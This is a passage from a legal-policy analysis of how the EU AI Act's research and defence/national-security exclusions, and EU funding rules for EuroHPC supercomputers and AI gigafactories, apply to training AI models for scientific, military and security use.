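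The Commission's July 2025 guidelines follow the same approach. Pistillo quotes their example of a model "used for internal processes" as support for covering internal deployment, but the example covers only uses that fall outside the recital's exception. The guidelines therefore support only part of Pistillo's position.

These conditions produce fairly sensible results for models trained on public machines:

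| Internal use | Do the model rules probably apply? |
|---|---|
| A university's physicists use their own model only to analyse experiments | No, the purpose is solely scientific research |
| A research centre's staff use its model to search old meeting notes | No, the process is internal and not essential to a service for others |
| A university uses its model to rank applicants | Yes, on the Commission's reading, because it affects people's rights |
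| A start-up's paid translation service depends on its unreleased model | Yes, on the Commission's reading, because the model is essential to the service |

AI developers that use their own models to build new ones are harder to classify. If the aim is a better commercial model, the work is product-oriented and Article 2(6) would not apply, even if the developer says that this is internal research and that no customer uses the internal model. It also becomes harder to argue that the internal model is not essential to the product as it does more of the work.

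This is already a practical question. Pistillo cites OpenAI's goal of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI said that month that it had met the goal. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum in November on the automation of AI research, among other technical developments.

### Can duties begin during development?

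The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign voluntarily, extends this work to "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But Article 2(8) excludes development before release from the Act, and Article 3(63) excludes unreleased models from the definition of a general-purpose model.

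The conflict largely disappears once a first version is on the market. The Commission treats later versions as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider can no longer describe their development as "prior to" release. A provider that keeps training a model after release therefore has to keep assessing the model's risks.

The Code cannot settle what the Act requires before a model's first release. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission presents the Code as a practical compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance. Signatories can promise more than the Act requires, but that does not change what it requires of everyone else.

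A better explanation is that a provider needs to do some work before release to comply on the day of release. It cannot assess a model's dangerous capabilities in a day, or document security measures it never took. On this view, a consortium planning to publish a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has good reason to start early, but it breaks no rule if it abandons the release and keeps the model for scientific study.

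The duty to notify the Commission fits this explanation less easily, because it can arise before training begins. A consortium could cite Article 2(8) and refuse to notify the Commission until it releases the model. The Commission could reply that a notification does not regulate the research and that Article 52 expressly provides for advance notice. The Commission seems to have the better argument if the consortium has firm plans to release the model. If it has no such plans, there is no future provider who would have to notify.

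This leaves a gap for dangerous models that nobody intends to release. Someone could steal the weights of a very capable research model from a shared supercomputer, and the theft would be as serious as that of a model on the market. For such a model, the security conditions set by EuroHPC and the computing centre may matter more than the AI Act.

### The Commission's promised guidelines

Michèle Finck, a legal scholar in Tübingen, has written an article about the "lost research exemption". According to the University of Tübingen's summary, she finds the exemptions ambiguous and hard to apply, which leaves researchers unsure when the Act covers their work. She doubts that they provide the safe space legislators intended and calls for clearer guidance.

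*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a position paper for AI scientists, goes further by proposing changes to the Act itself. It argues that the Act's duties could apply to many more researchers than the AI community realises, and that the scientific exemptions do not fit current research practice. Meszaros and colleagues want criteria for deciding when a system has moved from research into real use, and a way for publicly funded scientists to share results with companies without creating a loophole.

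The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* acknowledges requests for guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8) and undertakes to make this "a priority". The notice lists eleven pieces of guidance for 2026, mostly on high-risk systems, but guidelines on the research exemptions are not among them and have no date.

Guidelines on the research exemptions do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Work on high-risk systems has moved faster. Mayer Brown (2026) reported that in May the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying them. For now, researchers have only short official statements on the exemptions to go on. In its general summary, the Commission mentions research, development and prototyping before release but leaves out the separate exemption for scientific use.

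The guidelines may not help people who train language models, even once they are published. The only areas the Commission named were pre-clinical research and product development for medicines and medical devices. Guidance on those areas could explain when a hospital trial becomes real-world testing but leave open how a model is put "into service" and whether a university can publish a model's weights and still claim a purely scientific purpose. The Commission could answer both questions sooner by revising its existing guidelines on general-purpose models.

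## Testing the defence and national-security exclusion

A defence ministry that trains a model on a public supercomputer and keeps it for its own analysts is almost certainly outside the AI Act. A company that trains a general-purpose model and sells it only to armed forces has a weaker claim to exclusion, because the Act's main military exclusion covers AI systems and does not mention models. Police forces get no general exclusion, although the Act relaxes some duties for them.

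### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) has three parts. Under the first, which might be called the competence clause, the Act does not apply in areas outside the scope of EU law. It also must not affect member states' competences over national security, even when a state hands security tasks to a private company.

The systems exclusion takes an AI system out of the Act to the extent that someone places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes. The test is the system's purpose, so the exclusion applies equally to an army and a contractor, and a defence ministry's software is not exempt just because the ministry owns it.

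Finally, an output exclusion covers systems that never enter the EU. The Act normally applies to a foreign company if its system's output is used in the EU. Suppose a firm in Virginia analyses satellite images on its own machines and sends the results to a Polish army headquarters. The exclusion keeps the firm outside the Act, provided the headquarters uses the results only for defence. This clause also mentions only systems, not models, but that should rarely matter, because the Act has no equivalent rule that covers a foreign model because its output is used in the EU.

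### Different reasons for defence and national security

*Recital 24* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the defence and national-security exclusions separately. It bases the defence exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and on the special character of national and EU defence policy. Public international law governs that policy, and the recital describes that law as the better framework for AI used with lethal force. The recital bases the national-security exclusion on member states' sole responsibility for national security under the same article, the operational needs of security work, and the national rules that already apply to that work.

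The defence justification depends on another body of law to regulate military AI. The law of armed conflict still binds an army that uses a language model to pick targets. The national-security justification mainly concerns who has the power to legislate, and the "specific national rules" it refers to may be much stricter in some countries than in others.

Article 4(2) supports the exclusion less than the recital implies. It requires the Union to respect essential state functions, including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security. It describes only national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state, and it does not mention defence by name. The AI Act covers police systems even though law and order is also on the list, so being an essential state function does not by itself keep something outside EU law.

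### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of that year, added national security to the exclusion. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that seven other organisations endorsed, sets out both versions and proposes a narrower one. That version would have limited the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy and made any national-security exemption subject to EU law.

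Legislators instead widened the exclusion by adding "defence", covering systems modified for military, defence or national-security purposes, and applying it to any type of entity. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), dates the change to the final stages of the negotiations. She traces the wording to 2021, when member states tried to put an almost identical exception into a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications.

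The AI Omnibus left this wording unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows.

### Does the exclusion cover models?

Suppose a company uses commercial capacity at a gigafactory to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The company licenses the weights only to two defence ministries. On a literal reading of Article 2(3), it has placed a general-purpose model on the market and owes the full set of duties, but a purposive reading, which looks at what the exclusion is meant to achieve, would exempt it from all of them.

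The drafting history supports the literal reading. In the Slovenian draft that ECNL quotes, the exclusion for scientific research covered only "AI systems, including their output". The adopted research exclusion covers both AI systems and AI models. Legislators also rewrote the military exclusion but did not add models to it.

The Act's drafters may have had a reason to leave models out of the defence exclusion. The Act defines "intended purpose" only for AI systems, and a general-purpose model is by definition useful for many things. The purpose of a missile-guidance system is usually clear, but it is harder to say that a language model exists "exclusively" for defence when the same weights could write school reports. However, the research exclusion already applies a "sole purpose" test to models, which suggests that such a test is workable. A regulator could check the contract and the list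 of customers to see whether a model is only for defence.

The omission could also be a mistake. The core of the military exclusion dates from a proposal that had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and the final wording came late in the negotiations. The reasons Recital 24 gives for the exclusion apply as well to a model as to the software around it.

The literal reading also has awkward consequences. The company would have to publish a summary of its training content, which might include intelligence reports. It would also have to notify the Commission, which would have to add the model to a public list of models with systemic risk.

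#### Testing both readings against the Treaty

The cases below show that the Court of Justice does not read Article 4(2) as barring EU law from everything connected with national security. The Union can regulate a company's commercial activity even if the customer is an intelligence service. A literal reading of the exclusion is therefore compatible with the Treaty in principle, so Article 4(2) does not require the purposive reading.

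It becomes harder to defend when a particular duty would get in the way of a state's security work. The competence clause covers models as well as systems, so it could block that duty even if the systems exclusion does not apply. This suggests a middle course, in which one takes the model duties one at a time:

| Duty on the company | Likely effect on the ministries' security work |
|---|---|
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Little or none |
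| Technical documentation, which the AI Office can request | Some, if it reveals what the model can do |
| Public summary of the training content | Serious, if the training data came from secret sources |
| Notification, and reports of serious incidents | Serious, if they disclose military capabilities or failures |

This approach fits both texts better than either extreme, although the Act does not spell it out and a company would find it inconvenient. The legislators' choice of the word "systems" would still have some effect, and states would not have to disclose secrets to comply with a market regulation.

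The clauses leave a gap for models used in peacekeeping and humanitarian missions. ECNL asked about these missions, where soldiers are not obviously protecting their own country. An AI system for such a mission can qualify for the exclusion as "military", but on a literal reading a model cannot. The model would have to rely on the competence clause, which protects only national security and areas outside EU law. The EU's common security and defence policy covers peacekeeping, so a company selling a translation model for a mission abroad would struggle to argue that the work is outside EU law.

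#### No official answer yet

The Commission does not appear to have taken a public position on the gap. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) contain a detailed reading of Article 2(3), but they deal with bans that apply only to systems. The Commission's later guidelines on general-purpose models make no exception for military customers in their examples of placing a model on the market. Its online FAQ on which models the Act covers mentions the exclusion for scientific research but none for defence.

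This silence slightly supports the literal reading, but it may only mean that nobody has asked, since few companies have trained a large model from scratch for armed forces alone. A company planning to do so should ask the AI Office before delivering the model. It could also try to structure the contract to avoid the question.

### What "exclusively" means

Recital 24 has separate rules for systems with mixed purposes and for systems whose purpose changes.

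| What happens to the system | Result |
|---|---|
| A company supplies it only for defence, and the customer uses it only for that | The Act does not apply |
| A company supplies it for defence and also for policing or civilian work | The provider must comply with the Act, but the armed forces' own use stays outside |
| An agency uses a military system for something else, even temporarily | That agency must make sure the system complies |
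| An army uses a civilian or police system for defence, with or without changes | The army's use stays outside the Act |

A single civilian customer is enough to bring the provider under the Act. The European Commission gives the example of a company that offers a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance, for both law enforcement and national security. The company has to comply with the Act, but an intelligence agency that uses the system to gather intelligence does not, nor does a private firm the agency hires to do so.

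Vogiatzoglou concludes that companies serving both markets will have to build at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That seems to overstate the problem, since a company can sell the compliant version to everyone. It would need a second version only if compliance made the product worse for security work, for instance because a security agency wanted a function that the Act bans. Her suggestion that building a separate product just to escape the Act may not be profitable is more convincing.

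Recital 24 refers only to AI systems. If the exclusion also covers models, the recital's rules would presumably apply to them by analogy, and very few commercial models would qualify. A developer that offers its model through a public website and also has a defence contract is not supplying it exclusively for defence.

### Three military cases

#### A model trained for one ministry

Suppose the funding rules allow a defence ministry to train a language model on its government's share of a gigafactory, for use only by military analysts. The ministry never supplies the model to anyone else, so the duties for general-purpose models do not apply. The analysts' chat tool is an AI system that the ministry has put into service for its own use, but the defence and national-security exclusion for AI systems covers it.

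The ministry could quite easily lose this position if its personnel department started using the tool to rank applicants for civilian office jobs. Hiring accounts staff is not obviously a military purpose, and sorting job applicants is a high-risk use. Because it also affects people's rights, this internal use could count as placing the model on the market under the Commission's guidelines. One department's decision could therefore bring both the system and the model under the Act.

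The result is less certain if a company does the training, and it may depend on the contract. In its FAQ, the European Commission accepts that the organisation that trains a model may not be the one in charge of its development, and that contracts can help show who is. If the ministry commissions the model, controls the work and owns the weights, the company is developing it on the ministry's behalf. In that case, the ministry has not released anything, and the company has a good argument that it only delivered what its client ordered.

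A company that trains the model on its own initiative and then licenses it to the ministry looks much more like an ordinary supplier. ECNL raised this situation in its comments on the Slovenian draft, asking whether the Act would cover systems that companies develop without a prior order and market only to armies. The adopted text settles this for systems by excluding those "placed on the market" exclusively for military purposes, but the question remains open for models.

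The company might do better to sell only a finished military product with the model inside it. Recital 97 would normally treat the model as placed on the market along with the product. However, it also says that the duties for models apply "in addition to those for AI systems", which implies that the system has duties, and an excluded system has none. The company could reasonably argue that supplying an excluded system cannot trigger the rules for models, although no court has decided the point.

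#### An open civilian model adapted by an army

Suppose an army downloads Prelude, the openly licensed OpenEuroLLM model, trains it further on field manuals and uses it to draft supply plans. This is the easiest of the three cases. Under Recital 24, the army's use of a civilian product stays outside the Act whether or not the army modifies it. Prelude's provider keeps its duties because it released the model to the public, and the army's download adds no new ones.

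The army might train Prelude enough to exceed the one-third compute threshold for modified models. Even then, the army would be a provider only if it placed the new version on the market, which it has no reason to do.

A defence contractor could do the same work for the army. It would not normally become the provider of a new model if it stayed below the one-third limit. The finished planning tool is an AI system supplied only for defence, so the Act does not apply to that either. The gap for models therefore mainly affects companies that train their own models for armed forces. Competitors can avoid it by adapting somebody else's open model, even one from outside Europe. This gives companies a reason to use foreign models, even though the Union is paying for gigafactories partly to become less dependent on foreign AI.

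University partners in such a project who do not want an army to use their work can try to prevent it through the licence, but they risk losing the Act's relief for open-source models. The European Commission allows an open-source licence to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular categories of user. A ban on using the model to select human targets would have a reasonable chance of meeting this test. A ban on use by all armed forces seems less likely to meet it, because it would also stop a military hospital from translating patient leaflets.

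#### A military model released to civilian agencies

In the third case, the defence ministry's model turns out to be good at combining scattered reports into a single picture. The civil protection agency borrows the ministry's tool for two weeks during a flood. Later the police ask for a permanent copy, and eventually the ministry considers publishing the weights.

Using the tool in the flood already ends its exclusive military use, because Recital 24 expressly includes temporary and humanitarian uses. The civil protection agency has to make sure that the tool complies with the Act. According to the European Commission, compliance has to be verified before the new use begins, which is a heavy demand on an agency responding to a flood. If the tool only summarises weather and road reports, the Act may impose few requirements or none. Police use is different because several of the Act's bans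 and many of its high-risk categories concern law enforcement.

Recital 24 makes the agency that changes the system's purpose responsible for the system. The separate rules for models apply to the provider, which would be the defence ministry. It is uncertain whether giving the model to another public body free of charge counts as placing it on the market, for the reasons discussed earlier for research centres. It would be much harder to argue that a public release under the ministry's name falls outside the rules.

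By then the ministry may find it difficult to comply, because it would have to summarise training data it collected in secret, perhaps years before, and show that it had a copyright policy. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports similar worries about military systems. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned her that systems built on classified or biased data might fail EU standards when repurposed. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argued that a check at civilian release comes too late for regulators to examine how the developers collected the data and trained the model.

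A ministry that thinks it might release a model for civilian use could train the base model on unclassified text and save a copy before adding secret material. It could later release that copy and describe its training data without revealing secrets. This would not satisfy Ajanovic's demand for oversight of the military version, but it would solve most of the ministry's disclosure problem.

### The Court of Justice and private companies

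In *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, both decided on 6 October 2020, governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply to the measures at issue because they were national-security measures. The first case concerned British powers to make telecoms companies hand bulk data about people's communications to the intelligence agencies. The second concerned French and Belgian rules that required companies to retain such data.

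The Court disagreed. It held in *Privacy International* that a measure taken to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable", a passage the European Commission quotes in its guidelines. Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national-security exception to what a state does without involving private companies. Once a state imposes obligations on companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies and the Court can review the measure.

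The AI Act's exclusion makes no such distinction, because it applies "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou says this arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which she regards as part of the EU's primary law and so superior to the Act. If she is right, the Court could limit the exclusion to systems that governments build and run without private help. Few would qualify, because security agencies often lack the money and skills to build such systems alone, as she also notes.

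Her argument has a weakness. In the 2020 cases, member states wanted to escape rules that EU legislators had already imposed on telecoms companies, whereas in the AI Act the legislators chose not to regulate military and security systems. EU law does not generally require them to regulate every product they could. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also contrasted the privacy directive with an older data-protection law, which had excluded state security in general terms, whoever was processing the data. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", which puts it closer to the older law.

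The Court is more likely to interpret the exclusion strictly than to strike it down. It has long held that exceptions to EU law on security grounds must be narrow, so if a company claims to supply a system "exclusively" for national security, the Court will probably apply that word strictly.

The case law is more of a threat for models. On the literal reading, a company that licenses a model to a defence ministry cannot use the systems exclusion and must rely on the competence clause instead. That clause protects member states' powers, including when they entrust tasks to a company, but it does not generally exempt the company's business. The Court's approach in 2020 suggests that the company would have to explain how a given duty interferes with the state's security work. It could probably do so for the duty to summarise secret training data, but would have more trouble with the duty to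 have a copyright policy.

Even a complete exclusion from the AI Act leaves other EU law in place. Vogiatzoglou points out that data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when a security system relies on personal data that private companies collected. An intelligence service that trains a model on a telecoms company's customer records must therefore still follow EU rules, even if Article 2(3) excludes the model from the Act.

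### National security and policing

For public bodies, the most important distinction is between national security and policing, because they can lose the exclusion if they use AI for policing. The Act defines law enforcement as preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, as well as protecting the public against threats to "public security". The European Commission considers the Act to apply to every AI system used for these purposes, and to the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. Neither agency can call its work national security, because that is the responsibility of the member states.

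In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. In other judgments, the Court has held that road safety and the administration of justice are not matters of national security.

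Terrorism shows why the definition is difficult to apply. The Court gives it as an example of a national-security threat, but it is also a crime that police investigate and EU law regulates. The Court distinguishes national security from public security by the nature and seriousness of the threat and by the specific circumstances. Public security concerns the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply this test while a company is still building a product and does not know what threats its customers will face.

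During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) doubted that AI developers would distinguish between a tool for investigating an organised drug crime and one for investigating a bomb threat. A language model that finds patterns in seized messages would work equally well in both investigations.

Under Recital 24, the provider has to comply if the police are among the intended users, even if the intelligence service is the larger customer. A national police force that trains such a model on public compute should therefore plan to comply with the Act from the start. An interior ministry that runs both the police and the domestic intelligence service would need to keep the two uses apart, with separate access and records, if it wanted to defend the exclusion for the intelligence use.

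### Should the exclusion be this wide?

Recital 24 sets out governments' formal case for the exclusion, and its point about operational needs deserves more weight than critics tend to give it. Many of the Act's duties require disclosure to customers, regulators or the public, and an army has good reasons to keep secret how its systems perform and when they fail.

Supporters can also cite Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who told Besliu that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. Gambula argued that constitutional and sovereignty constraints prevent the EU from overseeing military AI centrally the way the US defence department does. Slijper was not persuaded, because military systems keep changing and approval at the time of purchase is a poor guide to a system two years later.

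ECNL and its allies object mainly to the national-security part of the exclusion. They feared that governments would use it to bring back practices the Act bans, such as live facial recognition in public places. As an example of how national-security claims can spread, they cited Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Governments nominally bought it for national security, but it was allegedly also used for law enforcement and led to human-rights violations around the world. According to Vogiatzoglou, other critics expect the same to happen in border management. The risk is greater because member states have no common definition of national security and nobody has to register a claim to the exclusion, which leaves the AI Office and national authorities to discover doubtful claims.

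ECNL also argued that the Act's requirements are "very basic". They mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure, and it seems perverse to drop them where errors do the most harm. This is a good argument for having such requirements, but a weaker one for having the Commission enforce them, because a defence ministry could demand the same tests in its own contracts and keep the results secret.

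The critics' case is strongest where other safeguards are weak. International law regulates the use of force in armed conflict much more fully than it regulates an intelligence service using a language model to read its own citizens' messages. Protection against such surveillance comes from national law, data-protection law and human-rights law, including the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. A country with independent courts and a well-staffed intelligence watchdog may manage well without the AI Act, but in a country without them, the exclusion removes one of the few outside checks.

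## Whether the funding rules allow defence work

Defence ministries can use EuroHPC machines more easily than they could in 2025, but some EU funding still comes with a ban on military research. The rules on who may use the machines, and for what, are in the funding programmes and EuroHPC's founding regulation. The AI Act's defence exclusion affects only whether a product has to meet the Act's requirements.

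The funding rules and the AI Act's exemptions are separate tests, and a project can pass one and fail the other. If a ministry trained a targeting model on EuroHPC hours reserved for civil research, the model would still be outside the Act, although EuroHPC could presumably cut off the ministry's access. If a start-up used dual-use funding (for work with both civilian and military applications) to build a drone navigation tool and sold it to farmers and armies, it would break no funding rule but would have to comply with the Act.

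### Horizon Europe's civil focus

Article 7(1) of the regulation that set up Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, requires the research and innovation the programme supports to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The EU pays for military research mainly through the European Defence Fund, which has its own regulation.

The rule concerns the research's purpose, not who does it, so a military hospital could presumably join a project on detecting cancer. The rule also doesn't obviously cover what third parties do with published results. If the universities in the opening example trained a translation model with a Horizon grant and an army later downloaded it, the project's focus would still have been civil. A civil focus would be harder to argue if the army had helped write the specification.

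In December 2025 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union made two exceptions in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), both for the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which backs start-ups and small companies with risky ideas. The Accelerator's ordinary support may include "potential dual-use applications", as long as it advances civilian use. Its scale-up investments may also go to critical defence technologies. Only companies established in the Union, Ukraine or certain other European countries can receive this defence funding, and foreign-controlled ones need government-approved guarantees.

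Neither exception helps a university consortium, whose ordinary Horizon grant still covers only civil work. The legislators described the change as a "targeted exception" and required the Commission to monitor how it is applied.

The exceptions affect access to computing. An industrial user with a link to Horizon funding qualifies for free gigafactory time, and a company with Accelerator support for a dual-use model now has that link. Small companies and scale-ups don't need it, so the change should matter mainly for somewhat larger firms.

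### Defence in the other programmes

The December regulation changed the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for deploying digital technology, much more than it changed Horizon Europe. Three of the amendments bear on AI computing:

- Article 3 now lists support for dual-use projects, services, skills and applications among the programme's aims.
- Article 4 adds deploying and operating AI factories and gigafactories to the programme's supercomputing objective.
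- Article 8 adds defence to the public-interest areas, such as health and education, that the programme helps to use technologies including supercomputing and AI.

Article 4, which gives the programme its new task of running gigafactories, does not mention defence, so the task is not itself a military one. But Article 4 contains no civilian restriction, and Article 8 expressly covers helping the defence sector to "access" these technologies. A ministry that wanted to train a purely military model could rely on Article 8. It would have more trouble relying on the new aim in Article 3, because a dual-use project needs a civilian side.

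For duly justified security reasons, a work programme may restrict dual-use calls to organisations established in the Union and controlled by member states or their nationals. The same restriction can apply to the computing capacity that a call pays for. Even the French subsidiary of an American defence company might therefore have no access to that capacity.

The Connecting Europe Facility, which funds transport, energy and digital networks, can now also support AI factories and gigafactories. It gives priority to projects that improve the performance or security of critical infrastructure. The programme already supports defence through military mobility, meaning the movement of troops and equipment.

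#### What the recitals add

The clearest statements about military AI are in the regulation's preamble. In Recital 4, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union wrote that gigafactories "should become key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the use of AI in defence technologies. In Recital 14, they linked AI factories and gigafactories to research with dual-use potential and to the defence industry, and wrote that next-generation models need extensive computing infrastructure for breakthroughs in several domains, including defence.

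Like those of the AI Act, these recitals can help a court interpret an unclear article, but they do not bind anyone by themselves or create a right that no article grants. The article closest to Recital 4 only adds defence technologies to the sectors covered by STEP, a scheme that steers money from existing programmes towards critical technologies, and does not mention gigafactories. An army therefore cannot cite Recital 4 to demand chips from EuroHPC.

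If somebody challenged EuroHPC's decision to give an army computing time paid for by Digital Europe, EuroHPC could cite Recital 14 as evidence that legislators had defence in mind when they added gigafactories to the programme. It could not use the recital to get around Horizon Europe's civil rule, because the legislators kept that rule and spelled out the exceptions in an article.

### EuroHPC's own rules on military users

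EuroHPC used to have its own civilian clause. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the use of its supercomputers "shall focus on civilian applications". This was weaker than Horizon Europe's rule because it left room for some military work. The preamble also expressly accepted cybersecurity applications that might be dual-use. But the clause covered all of a supercomputer's computing time, including the member states' share.

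The clause was removed in January 2026. The stated purpose of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) was to allow "civilian and security applications". The Council dropped the reference to civilian applications and kept public-sector applications among the permitted uses, which on a plain reading include those of a defence ministry.

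The deletion probably matters most for member states' own computing hours. A government choosing users for its share no longer has to consider whether a military project is compatible with a civilian focus. The Union's hours may still be subject to the conditions of the programme that funded them.

#### Does "security" include defence?

It is unclear how far the Council of the EU meant to open the machines to armies. The Commission's draft preamble named defence among the sectors that need large amounts of computing, but the Council removed the whole list of sectors from the final version. The Council also added the special access rules for gigafactory projects "related to security".

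"Security" here probably includes defence. The old rules already allowed dual-use cybersecurity and a good deal of ordinary police work, so deleting the civilian clause would have achieved little if the Council had wanted only those. The European Commission also presented security applications as additional to civilian ones. However, the word could be read more narrowly to mean policing, border control and protection against cyberattacks, because the Council wrote "security and defence" elsewhere in the same article, on who may join a gigafactory consortium, and could have done so here.

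The Governing Board can decide whether to allow defence work when it writes the access rules. The decision needs the support of the Union and of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of the participating states' total population. A single neutral country therefore could not stop armies from using the Union's share of the gigafactories, but the Commission, which represents the Union on the board, could.

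#### A route for the Union's own defence

Since 2021, EuroHPC has had one route for giving defence users access to its supercomputers. If the Union asks, the executive director must grant direct access in cases that the Union considers essential for "its security and defence". Users do not have to win an ordinary access call, and according to the 2021 preamble, the access can be temporary or permanent. The same route covers health, climate and other emergencies.

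Article 17(9), which contains this route, covers the supercomputers but not the gigafactories. It also refers to the Union's security and defence, so a national ministry could not invoke it just because a model would be useful to its own army. The ministry would have to persuade the Union to make the request. A model that analyses satellite images for a joint EU mission would have a better chance than one that schedules repairs to a single country's tanks.

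#### Conditions that suit armies badly

Being allowed to use a supercomputer does not make it suitable for secret work. Several conditions that the Council of the European Union set in 2021 for EuroHPC supercomputers would be awkward for a defence ministry or its contractors:

- Users of the Union's time must take an open-science approach to sharing what they learn, unless they are small companies working on their own innovations.
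- Hosting centres must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on the use of computing time every year.
- Security must be the same for all users in the same category, except on industrial-grade machines, so classified work would probably need a category of its own.
- Larger companies pay market prices for commercial use, which may take up at most 20% of the Union's time on each machine.

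The Governing Board can set specific access conditions for different types of users and applications, and it defines the terms of direct access under Article 17(9). It can also make a particular call stricter than the regulation, for example by limiting it to civilian research. An applicant with a military project therefore needs to check the terms of the call as well as Article 16.

For gigafactories, the regulation requires annual data only on the Union's access time. A ministry using its own government's share, or renting chips commercially, would have less to report to EuroHPC. It would still need to know who operates the site and who could see its data. Foreign companies may join a consortium if they meet certain requirements, including safeguarding classified information, but meeting them does not by itself make the machine suitable for secret work.

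### Which money could pay for a military training run

Several sources can fund a single machine, and each has different rules. The ceilings below cover everything EuroHPC does, not just gigafactories.

| Source | EuroHPC ceiling | Could it pay for a military training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | €1.66 billion | Generally no |
| Digital Europe | €2.14 billion | Probably, and most easily for a dual-use project |
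| Connecting Europe Facility | €320 million | Possibly, as part of the infrastructure |
| European Defence Fund | None set | Yes, if the Union allocates some of it to computing |
| Participating states | Must at least match the Union | Yes, subject to national rules |
| Private investors and customers | None | Yes, subject to the contract and security screening |

Under the 2021 regulation, Digital Europe paid to buy and run the computers, Horizon Europe paid for research projects, and Connecting Europe paid to link the machines together. The civil rule therefore applied to the research projects and was unlikely to affect the hardware.

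In January 2026 the Council of the EU deleted the paragraphs that kept these tasks apart. It also capped the Union's contribution at about €4.12 billion, €1.04 billion more than in the 2021 regulation. Horizon Europe, the programme with the strictest civil-use rule, supplies €760 million (73%) of the increase, although the new law reserves €160 million of the programme's total for quantum research. Horizon Europe money can apparently now help pay for gigafactories.

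#### Does the civil rule follow the money?

If EuroHPC bought gigafactory time with Horizon Europe money and gave it to a defence ministry, the ministry could argue that its training run was not an activity "under Horizon Europe". It could say that Horizon Europe had paid only for computing capacity, which is neither civil nor military.

That argument looks weak. The ministry's reading would let the programme give a military project millions of chip-hours but not pay a researcher's salary on it, even though computing can be one of the largest costs of an AI project. EuroHPC would be safer reserving hours bought with Horizon Europe money for civil work.

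To do so, it would have to keep its own accounts, because Article 12b does not divide the Union's share of a gigafactory's time by programme. If EuroHPC divided the hours in the same proportions as its overall ceilings, about 40% would be for civil work only. At a medium site where the Union could use 4,250 H100-equivalents, that would leave about 2,550 for possible military use. At 40% utilisation, that capacity would take 115 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, compared with 69 days for the full share. The actual split could be quite different, because EuroHPC might pay for a given site from only one programme.

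#### Combining funds

Under the December regulation, a project supported by another Union programme can also get money from the European Defence Fund, provided the two contributions do not cover the same costs. Each programme's rules apply to its own contribution. For example, a consortium could use the Defence Fund to pay engineers and prepare secret data, and train the model on computing time paid for by Digital Europe. If Horizon Europe paid for the computing time instead, that time would still be restricted to civil use, despite the Defence Fund grant.

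The Defence Fund could also contribute to EuroHPC directly, since the Council of the EU allows additional money from other Union programmes. For gigafactories, the participating states or other members would have to add a commensurate amount. This would be a fairly simple way to buy Union hours for armed forces, because nobody would have to work out whether civil research money had paid for them.

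The rules for a state's own share of computing time are usually simpler, but national money does not always fund all of it. Governments may finance their contributions from EU recovery or regional funds, which have their own conditions. A defence ministry using these hours should ask its finance ministry where the money came from. Renting private capacity avoids this question, but the ministry then has to pay for every hour.

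#### The next EU budget

The exceptions to Horizon Europe's civil-only rule apply to the current EU budget period, which ends in 2027. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union expressly left the rules for the next period to later negotiations. The gigafactories are not due to open until 2028, so most of their military users would arrive after the current programmes have ended.

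The Union's committed funding for the first phase will presumably keep the conditions of the programmes it came from, even though the Union will pay it out over five years. Funding for the second phase would follow whatever rules legislators adopt for 2028 to 2034. Two blocks of computing time at the same gigafactory could therefore have different rules on military research because the Union committed the money under different budgets.

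### Dual-use funding and the AI Act's exclusion

Dual-use funding makes developers more likely to build the same models for civilian and military customers. The AI Act's defence exclusion does not exempt suppliers of these models, because it requires an exclusively military, defence or national-security purpose.

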